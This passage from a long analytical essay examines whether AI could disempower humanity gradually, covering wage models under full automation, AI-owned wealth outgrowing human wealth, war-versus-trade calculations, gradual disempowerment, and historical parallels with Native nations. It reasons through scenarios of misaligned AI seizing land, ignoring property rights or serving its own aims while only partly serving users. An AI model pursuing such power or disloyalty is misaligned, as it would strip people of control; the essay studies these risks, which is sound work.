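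The theorem also takes each side's resources as given. The person in the example could feed herself without trade, so a guarantee that she will do better than that is worth something. If she rented her kitchen and the landlord replaced her with a better tenant, she could make nothing alone, and the guarantee would be almost worthless. The theorem also assumes that nobody takes her property by force.

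### Food or electricity from the same land

Barnett imagines AI systems bidding up the price of land until people can't afford food. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of land. If each square metre receives 200 watts of sunlight on average, and solar panels turn 20% of it into electricity, the same land could produce 80 kilowatts, about 800 times the power a human body uses.

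The area is about right. The world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for a little over 8 billion people, or just under 0.2 hectares each. Including pasture roughly triples the figure, though a mostly plant-based diet needs less. An average of 200 watts, counting nights and winters, fits a sunny farming region, but Britain gets little more than half as much. Ordinary panels do convert about 20% of sunlight. The main problem is that real solar farms leave gaps between the rows, so they average only about 10 watts per square metre of land, which makes 20 kilowatts a more realistic figure.

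A farmer wouldn't have to match the full value of this electricity, because the producer has to pay for the panels. Over a year, 20 kilowatts comes to about 175,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about $8,800 at 5 cents each. If panels and upkeep cost 4 of those 5 cents, the producer could offer at most about $1,750 a year in rent.

Whether a worker could outbid the producer for land depends on how much electricity it takes to replace her. Suppose land is the only scarce resource, and an AI can do her job on 1 kilowatt, which takes 100 square metres of land to generate. An employer will pay her no more than the rent on those 100 square metres, but she needs 20 times as much land to feed herself. She could live on her wages only if replacing her took at least 20 kilowatts. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it seems physically possible for AI workers to need far less than that.

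This is a distant problem for farmland as a whole. Panels can go on roofs and in deserts, and covering 1% of the world's land with them would produce about 15 trillion watts, roughly four fifths of today's energy supply. The calculation also assumes the worker has to rent land. If she owned the 0.2 hectares, she could grow food there or lease the land at the higher price.

### When machines can do most tasks

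*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks, some of which take more computing to automate than others. The economy needs all of them, because doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. As fewer tasks remain, more people crowd into each, and wages start to fall. Eventually there isn't enough of this work for everyone. Some people then have to do jobs that machines can also do, and competition brings everyone's pay down to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

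This can happen well before full automation. If the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as human labour, labour stops being scarce once people are essential to fewer than one task in 11. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and drop by about 85% in total. Investment in more machines delays the drop, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The table gives the results of four simulations.

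| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid wave, followed by slow progress on the hardest tasks | They collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

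With the starting values in these simulations, full automation would cut wages by nearly two thirds. But the simulations assume that people can make more of everything except labour. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, which earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even with the slowest automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Wages could keep growing if societies reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

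The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that we can't predict from theory alone whether wages will fall. In nearly all models, full automation greatly increases output and greatly reduces the share of it that goes to workers, and wages depend on both. Trammell also rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation of how low wages would settle, because equally reasonable assumptions could give any answer.

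He compares adding robots to adding people. A larger population doesn't lower wages if capital grows along with it and doubling all labour and capital also doubles output. Wages reliably fall only if robots are close substitutes for people and doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output, for example because land is limited. Trammell adds that wages can also fall without a shortage of land, if investors switch from tools that help people work to machines that work alone.

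Barnett's argument relies on land. In a simple version of his model, the wage is

*w* = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and AI), *K* is capital, *W* is land, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplies labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays the same, wages fall by half. Technology that doubled *A* would restore them. Barnett thinks progress could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. His guess is that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

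When all workers are human, wages below subsistence eventually shrink the workforce, which pushes pay back up to subsistence. Barnett points out that AI would remove this floor, since wages could fall to the cost of running an AI.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy could grow without. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

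*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing.

A worker then earns the value of the computing she saves. If replacing her would take 100 units of computing, each worth 50 cents a day, she earns $50 a day, and she still earns $50 if the economy's computing grows a thousandfold. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because AI would take it over if people charged more than the computing would cost. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero as computing grows. Even on a high estimate of the brain's computing power, all human brains together perform about 10²⁸ operations a second, while Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy's computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

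Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, so they would work outside it only if that paid at least as much.

This result appears to conflict with Korinek and Suh's because the two comparisons have different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy in which people work without any computing. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines already doing about 61% of tasks, which makes human labour scarce and expensive. In their basic model too, wages after full automation equal those with no automation at all. Workers lose the extra pay they earned while production with machines still required human labour.

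Restrepo's guarantee covers workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AGI would have to outbid the rest of the economy for it. Restrepo expects the resulting loss to workers to be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of such resources. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, which helps workers only if they own some of the land.

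### If computing stays scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. Suppose one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. If only one unit is available, the AI should do the engineering and the human should work as the doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive a doctor.

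This works because the unit of computing can't do two jobs at once. If another unit cost $50, someone would use it to treat the patient. The human doctor, who does a fifth as much, could then charge no more than about $10. Smith replies that cheaper computing makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and keeps raising the value of its time. In Restrepo's basic model, that value instead falls towards a fixed level above zero. Wages can keep growing only if something else makes computing more productive, as in Restrepo's extension where AI also does scientific research, and even then labour's share of income goes to zero.

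People would do better if some of their work stayed very hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include tasks that people find effortless but that can take enormous amounts of computing, such as walking and handling objects. If those tasks are essential and computing has an upper limit, people may keep doing them indefinitely, and labour may keep a positive share of income.

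As long as people remain essential, a smaller share of income for labour doesn't have to mean lower pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, so more automation should raise pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that AI's effects on labour's share and on wages depend on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms can replace workers with AI. More AI reduces labour's share if this elasticity is above 1. If physical capital earns a third of income and its quantity is fixed, wages fall only if the elasticity is above 3.

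*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Output is 32% higher, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a whole would earn about 1% less than without AI, while owners of capital would earn about 80% more.

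Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely this scenario is, and they expect wages to rise in the long run as people build more capital. But that result depends on capital still needing human labour, which it would not under full automation.

### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save their jobs. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and that both became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. Some human jobs could survive in the same way, but there might not be enough for everyone who wants one.

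Smith sees energy as people's weak point because they need it, unlike computing, and AI owners could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. He thinks bottlenecks in chip manufacturing may prevent this, since the machines that make chips can't be used to grow wheat. In a preface to the 2026 version of his essay, he also recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land.

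The comparison between workers and the horses that cars replaced is a good answer to the claim that there will always be well-paid work. It doesn't show that people would become poor, unless wages were their only income. Unlike horses, which owned nothing and had no say in how many of them people bred, people own property and make laws.

### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income goes to capital, how well people live depends on who owns the capital. Suppose output per person rises from $60,000 to $600,000 while the average wage falls from $40,000 to $4,000. Someone with an average share of the capital would receive $596,000 from it, but someone who owned nothing would lose 90% of her income. If a tenth of the income from capital were shared equally among everyone, she would have $63,600, which is more than the average person had before.

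In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize works on automating labour, expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they also have income from other sources, such as investments. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely. In the past, tools such as hammers lost value as the rich accumulated more of them than there were workers to use them. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel consider a global progressive tax on capital essentially the only remedy.

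Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare several remedies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They find that a tax on AI services would eventually become irrelevant, because the machines that AI runs on would be the scarce input and their owners would receive nearly all income. They favour taxing capital to pay for a universal income, or giving everyone an unsellable share of the capital itself.

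These remedies assume that people own the machines or can tax their owners. Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems keep what they earn and invest it. Even if these systems respect human property, their part of the economy grows so much faster that the human share shrinks towards zero. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property, which they hope will prevent conflict between humans and AI, could lead to an economy like this. Growiec and colleagues warn that humans and AI systems might then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could ignore human property rights.

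### Income and power

Trade can increase people's income while reducing their power. In Restrepo's formula, the owners of computing receive *A* × *Q* whether or not anyone else works. Workers could therefore be better paid than ever and still gain nothing by going on strike, because the owners would lose nothing. Restrepo says that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in his AGI economy.

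This also weakens the argument that trade gives AI systems a reason to leave people alone. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison of people living alongside AGI to ants living alongside people. Some argue that an AGI would still find it worthwhile to trade with people, because its own time is limited. In Restrepo's model there would be trade, but all the gains would go to people. If AI systems owned the computing, they would lose no income by ending the trade, and they might gain by taking people's land.

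People living on dividends or a universal income would be in a similar position. They could be rich, and so have a great deal of power-to, for as long as someone enforced their property rights or kept making the payments, but their work would no longer give anyone a reason to do either. Voluntary exchange lets people refuse bad bargains, but it can't protect the value of their labour, keep the land they need affordable, or secure their title to what they own.

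Wages could also collapse in a country whose citizens still controlled its laws. Those citizens could vote to tax capital and make up the loss, as in the example where a tenth of capital's income was enough. Citizens who had lost that control might be unable to replace an income that someone else decided to stop.

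## Influence over shared decisions when total wealth grows

Defenders of the last step argue that influence over shared decisions differs from wealth. When two parties want incompatible things, one can gain influence over the outcome only if the other loses it. No amount of growth lets a town both flood a valley for a reservoir and keep it dry, even though Parsons was right that a society's total power can grow. If the defenders are right, honest trade could make everyone richer while people lost their influence.

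### Growing richer with a smaller share

Suppose people own 90 units of wealth, which grow by 2% a year, and AI systems own 10 units, which grow by 20% a year.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 30 years, people are about 80% richer and nobody has taken anything from them, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 90% to about 6%. They lose their majority in year 14. The growth rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the gap between them. If AI wealth grew by 10% a year instead, people would still own 48% of the total after 30 years.

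Suppose people want to keep a valley as a park, AI systems want to fill it with data centres, and the owner will sell to the highest bidder. If each side is willing to spend 1% of its wealth, people can bid 0.9 units at the start and the AI systems can bid 0.1. Thirty years later, people can bid 1.6 units and the AI systems can bid 24.

People's share of influence could also fall faster than their share of wealth. Christiano once considered a world in which unaligned AI owns 1% of everything but spends all of it on influencing the long-term future, while people spend only a tenth of what they have on this. He thought the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. If people and AI systems spent these same fractions of their wealth in year 30 of the example, the human share of influence would be about 0.7%.

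### When the share matters

How much influence people lose depends on how decisions are made. If shareholders vote by number of shares and all the AI systems vote together, people win every vote until year 14 and none afterwards. If each side's chance of getting its way is proportional to what it spends on lobbying, human influence declines gradually. In an election where only people can vote, AI wealth matters only indirectly, for example by paying for campaigns. People can therefore protect some of their influence by keeping certain decisions out of the market.

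Military strength is also relative, but people's smaller share of wealth doesn't necessarily lead to war. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of wealth, and war would destroy 20% of everything. In year 30, the AI systems already own 94% of the total, but if they fought, they could expect to end up with only about 75% of it. They would have more to gain from fighting if their military strength had grown faster than their wealth.

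For many purposes, people's share of total wealth hardly matters. Someone with 80% more money can buy 80% more food or medicine if prices stay the same, however rich anyone else is. If people and AI systems both want the valley to remain a park, it makes little practical difference who decides. A law protecting the park would also protect it from a much richer bidder. But keeping that law is also a shared decision, so people need enough influence to defend it.

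### Refusing a trade that would enrich both sides

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether countries will cooperate whenever both would benefit. A country's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal, and its relative gain is how much more it gets than its partner. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explains that one school assumes states mainly want absolute gains and is hopeful about cooperation, while another assumes they care about relative gains and expects more conflict. Powell argues that whether states cooperate may depend on their circumstances rather than on what they want. Even a state that cares only about its own wealth has reason to worry about its partner's larger gain if the partner could use that gain to attack it.

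Suppose, for example, that people and AI systems own 100 units of wealth each, and a trade would give people 10 more and the AI systems 40 more. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its wealth, so being somewhat richer is a large military advantage. After the trade, the AI systems would win with a probability of about 0.62.

If war would destroy 20% of everything, fighting would be worth about 124 units to the AI systems, less than the 140 they would already have, so people could safely accept the trade. If war would destroy only 5%, fighting would be worth about 147 units to the AI systems and 91 to people. People would then be better off refusing the trade and keeping their 100 units, because neither side gains by attacking when they are equally strong.

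The two sides might still avoid a war by bargaining, as in Fearon's model. People would then end up with 91 to 103 units. To be better off than if they had refused the trade, they would need at least three quarters of what peace saved. A better solution is to change the terms of the trade. If each side gained 25 units, both would be richer and neither would have a reason to attack.

Refusing to trade may not preserve much influence. Suppose that without trade, human wealth in the first example would grow by 1% a year and AI wealth by 15%. After 30 years, people would own about 15% of the total, compared with 6% with trade. Their share would still be small, and they would have a quarter less wealth than if they had traded.

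In some disputes, a side can gain only by getting a larger share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the disputed border between India and China. Accepting the current line may improve relations, but China keeps the land and India gets less than it wants.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

The cases so far have assumed that AI systems own wealth and have goals that people don't share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system set out to gain power. It therefore reaches the same conclusion as the Problem of Power-Seeking without relying on that argument's third step.

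Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them directly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The researchers expect AI to remove much of the second reason and, as a result, to weaken the direct controls as well.

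A company might replace its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors that refused to do the same might go out of business. Managers and investors could be replaced for the same reason. Every step might be legal and profitable, but people would lose their bargaining power as workers and, if their incomes fell behind, much of their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than before but have a smaller say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet their basic needs. The example with 90 and 10 units is a case of relative disempowerment.

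Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that made their followers unproductive or killed them tended not to last, because the groups that held them did badly. If AI provides most of what people read and watch, and much of their companionship, ideas could spread even if they benefited no one. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might never notice the loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to test whether people have lost influence. Tastes and values have always changed, and if people are happy with a change, we need some other way to tell whether they have lost influence or just changed their minds.

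States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and one with automated police and armies doesn't have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens a fairly high standard of living while allowing them little political power. That may make them better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable.

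These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits lobbying against laws that would stop them. People who have lost their wages may turn to the state for support just as the state becomes less dependent on them.

There is little direct evidence yet that delegating work to AI reduces people's influence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, and describes a broader loss of influence as a possible future. Supervisors can still control what AI does, but they may lose that control if checking its work takes so long that companies stop asking them to do it.

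### Who would own the AI

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, first argues that even if wages disappear, the income from AI will by default go to the people who own the companies and machines. AI systems won't accumulate wealth unless the law lets them keep what they earn. Even then, it may be easy to make so many of them that competition drives their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

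Suppose people in the first example used such a tax to take half of the AI systems' gains each year and added the money to their own wealth. After 30 years they would have about 360 units, four times what they started with, and their share would be 67% instead of 6%. If the same growth rates continued, their share would never fall below about 56%. But people would have to introduce the tax while they still had the influence to do so, and keep it in force.

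If people own the AI, the table describes two groups of people. Those who own AI start with 10% of the wealth and end up with 94%, while everyone else gets richer but loses nearly all influence over anything that money can decide. The critic accepts that AI could concentrate power in this way, but doubts that every human would lose power. The critic thinks that if AI systems do what their owners want, complete disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations.

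This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. But even if it holds, a few owners could still dominate most people.

One participant in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that human ownership may not last. The participant expects legal rights for AI to be the most important way it could break down, and probably the earliest. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property might therefore reduce the risk of war while making gradual disempowerment more likely.

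### AI that acts for people

People can hand decisions to AI without losing influence. A citizen who has no time to read a 900-page bill has little say over what is in it. If an AI read it for her, explained how it would affect her and negotiated on her behalf, she might have more influence than before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues also see AI delegates as a possible remedy.

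The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes this further in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that if AI systems can be made to serve individual people faithfully at little extra expense, at least some people will keep their power. Shareholders and officials don't want to lose control, so they will ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would cause that, and oppose it if so. They wouldn't have to cooperate with one another to do this. Greenblatt accepts that power might be distributed very unequally and that most of the biosphere might be destroyed.

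Several replies question whether faithful AI would be enough:

- Competition might punish caution. If an AI can simulate a long meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits for people to deliberate may lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt answers that people could let their AI systems decide for them and still benefit from the decisions.
- AI systems might serve institutions. Companies and governments build most of them, and one of the paper's authors argues that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.
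- People might not want good advice. An AI that respects its user's wish not to question cherished beliefs could be faithful and still let the user make a terrible mistake. Some decisions also need nearly everyone to take part. If half of all governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

A minority that listens to good advice can protect its own investments and so keep its share of the world's wealth. But as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, good advice doesn't protect a minority's influence in a majority vote. If people voted on how to use the stars, those who had thought carefully about it could be outvoted.

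The critic's strongest version of the argument also relies on AI that is only partly faithful. Suppose everyone has to use AI to stay competitive, and these systems deliver a little of what their users want while spending over 99% of the resources on their own aims. Each user might still do better than a rival without AI, even as humanity's total share shrank. The critic finds this coherent but doubts it would last, because people could assign millions of AI systems to research how to make AI more faithful. This would help only if the systems doing the research were faithful enough to solve the problem.

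### Whether people would resist

A gradual loss of influence would give people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI when it threatens their jobs or independence, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Countries with different laws and institutions are also unlikely to follow the same path.

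This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once. But the screenwriters could withhold work their employers needed, and workers in Restrepo's AGI economy could not. Resistance would therefore probably work best early, before most people felt much harm. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

### Earth for people and the galaxy for AI

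Bales describes a case in which people keep nearly everything they have now. They control most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. This might happen because the systems care slightly about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough, and secure enough against a surprise attack, that taking Earth isn't worth the risk.

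Bales considers people in this case largely disenfranchised but leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, which he thinks depends partly on how bad the outcome is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction, and that calling this disempowerment involves judging which kinds of influence matter.

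How much people have lost also depends on what we compare the outcome with. People don't control the galaxy today, so they have lost very little compared with the present, but almost everything compared with a future in which they settled the galaxy themselves. Carlsmith's argument is about humanity's long-term potential, so the second comparison is the relevant one, though it's less clear that it applies if people would never have left Earth without AI.

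Bales adds that the AI systems' control of the galaxy might be less regrettable if they built something morally valuable, and that it would matter whether morality is satisfied by one flourishing planet or demands that we use vast resources well whenever we can. If the systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. But that wouldn't mean people should create them, because people would be deciding whether to share the galaxy before there was anyone to share it with.

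Whether people on Earth had lost a say in shared decisions would depend on how much the two civilisations affected each other. If neither could affect the other, as in Turner's divided world, people could govern themselves without a vote on what happened around distant stars. But if the AI systems wanted to surround the Sun with collectors, Earth's sunlight would depend on a decision over which people had almost no influence.

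## What history shows about unequal groups

Nobody can yet observe how a much stronger AI would treat people, but unequal groups have often lived side by side. Critics of the last step point out that the weaker group has often avoided serious harm. Defenders point to colonial conquest and to species that people have wiped out without hostility.

### Differing values without constant conquest

Barnett makes the critics' point in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He takes his opponents to believe that powerful agents who don't fully share your values will have a convergent reason to take over the world from you by violence, and he replies that this "proves too much". Almost nobody shares his values, partly because each person cares most about their own life, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. He argues that if the claim were true, there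 would have been far more attempts at violent takeover.

This is a good answer to the claim as Barnett words it, but most defenders don't need a claim that broad. Someone who tried to conquer everyone else would almost certainly fail, and would give up a tolerable life to try. So under Carlsmith's condition for attempting a takeover, we should expect the restraint that Barnett observes. A better test would look only at cases where one party could overpower another fairly easily and had something to gain. Even then, the stronger party doesn't always attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to rule the world, although it had few bombs at first and such a war would have been very destructive.

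Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett that the Neanderthals died out even though violence was dangerous for modern humans too, no single human was in charge, and humans often fought one another. Barnett agreed that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition with a more intelligent one, but denied that this happens *by default* whenever the two have different values. One extinction can't show that it happens by default, and this one is weak evidence even that it sometimes happens. Barnett doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent, and archaeologists still disagree about how far modern humans caused their disappearance.

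### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

Brennan-Marquez's Open Philanthropy contest essay, *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, extends the comparison to other species. It responds to Bostrom's unfinished fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. Readers can easily guess that the owl will turn on the sparrows. Brennan-Marquez thinks this guess is too gloomy, because agents with conflicting aims usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other.

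Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because getting rid of them all would take far more effort. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Brennan-Marquez argues that greater AI ability wouldn't make catastrophe more likely, because whatever made it easier for an AI to destroy people would also make it easier to avoid them or work with them.

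One difficulty is deciding what to count. Brennan-Marquez notes that people avoid or ignore far more ocean species than the total number of mammal species they have ever met. But most of those ocean species live where people have little reason to go, whereas AI systems will start out where people live. Thorstad's objection to counting states also applies here, because we can't tell from the number of harmless relationships which of them ours with AI would resemble.

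Greater ability can also make indifference more dangerous. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. The city grew over the dunes, and nobody has seen the butterfly alive since the early 1940s. People had nothing against it, and leaving a few more dunes alone would hardly have slowed the city's growth. A village on the same site might not have harmed it. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have destroyed many rainforest species in this way, but regards such cases as a small share of all relationships between species.

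Some outcomes that Brennan-Marquez considers acceptable would also count as disempowerment. An AI might keep people much as people keep cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. These people might live well but would have no say in the course of civilisation.

Brennan-Marquez's best point, which follows Grace, is that we might gladly pay ants to work in spaces too small for us if we could talk to them. People can talk to AI systems, whereas the butterfly could not talk to the builders of San Francisco. Cases in which both sides could talk, trade and make promises are therefore closer to our situation with AI.

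### Trade in furs and demand for land

The North American fur trade is one of the best documented relationships between unequal groups. Beaver hats were fashionable in Europe for about 300 years, and European traders depended on Indigenous hunters for the pelts. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous Perspectives on the Fur Trade*, the trade took place in a largely Indigenous space until the late nineteenth century. Anishinaabe and Dakota communities expected newcomers to become relatives, often by marriage or adoption, before trading with them.

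*The Indian and the Fur Trade* (Peterson and Afinson, 1985), a review of historical research, describes the geographer Arthur Ray's portrait of the Cree and Assiniboine as shrewd buyers. These buyers played English and French traders off against each other, and their exact demands led European manufacturers to improve their goods. Historians disagree about whether the trade made Indigenous people dependent on Europeans. Some argue that hunters lost control of their livelihoods, but Toby Morantz found that inland Cree near James Bay remained subsistence hunters throughout the eighteenth century.

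Several changes then weakened the Indigenous side. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains that after Britain took over France's colonies, the rivalry in eastern and central Canada was between companies instead of empires, and the two largest companies merged in 1821. Smallpox and other diseases spread along the trade routes. Cheaper fabrics and new fashions reduced the demand for fur, and Facing History dates the end of fur's dominance to the gold rush of 1858. In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company transferred its claim to a vast area of western and northern Canada to the Canadian government for £300,000, and nobody consulted the Indigenous nations who lived there.

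Fur traders needed Indigenous people because furs were hard to get without their skills. Miners and farmers mostly wanted the land and saw the people living on it as an obstacle. Salib and Goldstein's condition for peace between people and AI is that people must keep having something useful to offer. Indigenous people met that condition with the fur traders but not with the miners and farmers.

In the United States, historians can date the shift more closely. Carlos, Feir and Redish show in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the early republic recognised Native nations as sovereign and made treaties with them for land. Colonial powers had done the same earlier, partly because they weren't strong enough to defeat the Native nations, according to an encyclopedia entry from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards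 the settlers. Native nations, many of them poor and under pressure from settlers, rarely had any choice but to sell their land.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, digitised almost 600 treaties and used their wording to measure how harsh their terms were. The terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century as the United States became stronger. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, but Spirling found that this made little difference to the terms. Spirling later wrote a summary titled *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*.

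### Whether a treaty counts as peace

Critics can find support in the same history. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, argue that settlers and Native nations fought or negotiated depending on which meant smaller losses. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney attribute the change largely to the standing army that the government set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Settlers had good reason to negotiate when they had to do their own fighting, but less once soldiers would fight for them at public expense. An AI that could leave the danger and expense of a conflict to others might also have less reason to negotiate.

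But people could lose as much through a treaty as in a battle. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their nation's authority, signed away all its land in the Southeast. Three years later the U.S. Army enforced the agreement, and thousands of Cherokee died during the removal to the west. This agreement counts as peaceful in a comparison of treaties with battles. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) argues more generally that coercion often continued even where the two sides avoided open war.

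The prices paid also suggest unequal bargaining. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the total paid for Native land by the twentieth century at some $800 million. That is about 42 cents an acre across the roughly 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States. From 1820, the government usually charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, argues that the government's military strength lowered the prices it had to pay.

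Carlos and colleagues distinguish buying land from gaining the right to make its laws, which matters for proposals to let AI systems own property. A Canadian who buys a house in the United States doesn't bring it under Canadian law. But if outsiders buy enough land, the community around them may find it harder to enforce its own rules. Carlos and colleagues found that even light settlement nearby sped up the transfer of Native land. AI systems that bought land one plot at a time could similarly weaken a town's control over its own affairs without breaking any law.

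Native nations also couldn't rely on an agreement with one party to restrain the others. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that in the 1780s, General Josiah Harmar's troops evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, but more settlers kept coming. A promise from one AI developer or one AI system might protect people just as poorly if it didn't bind the others.

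### Trade and war between states

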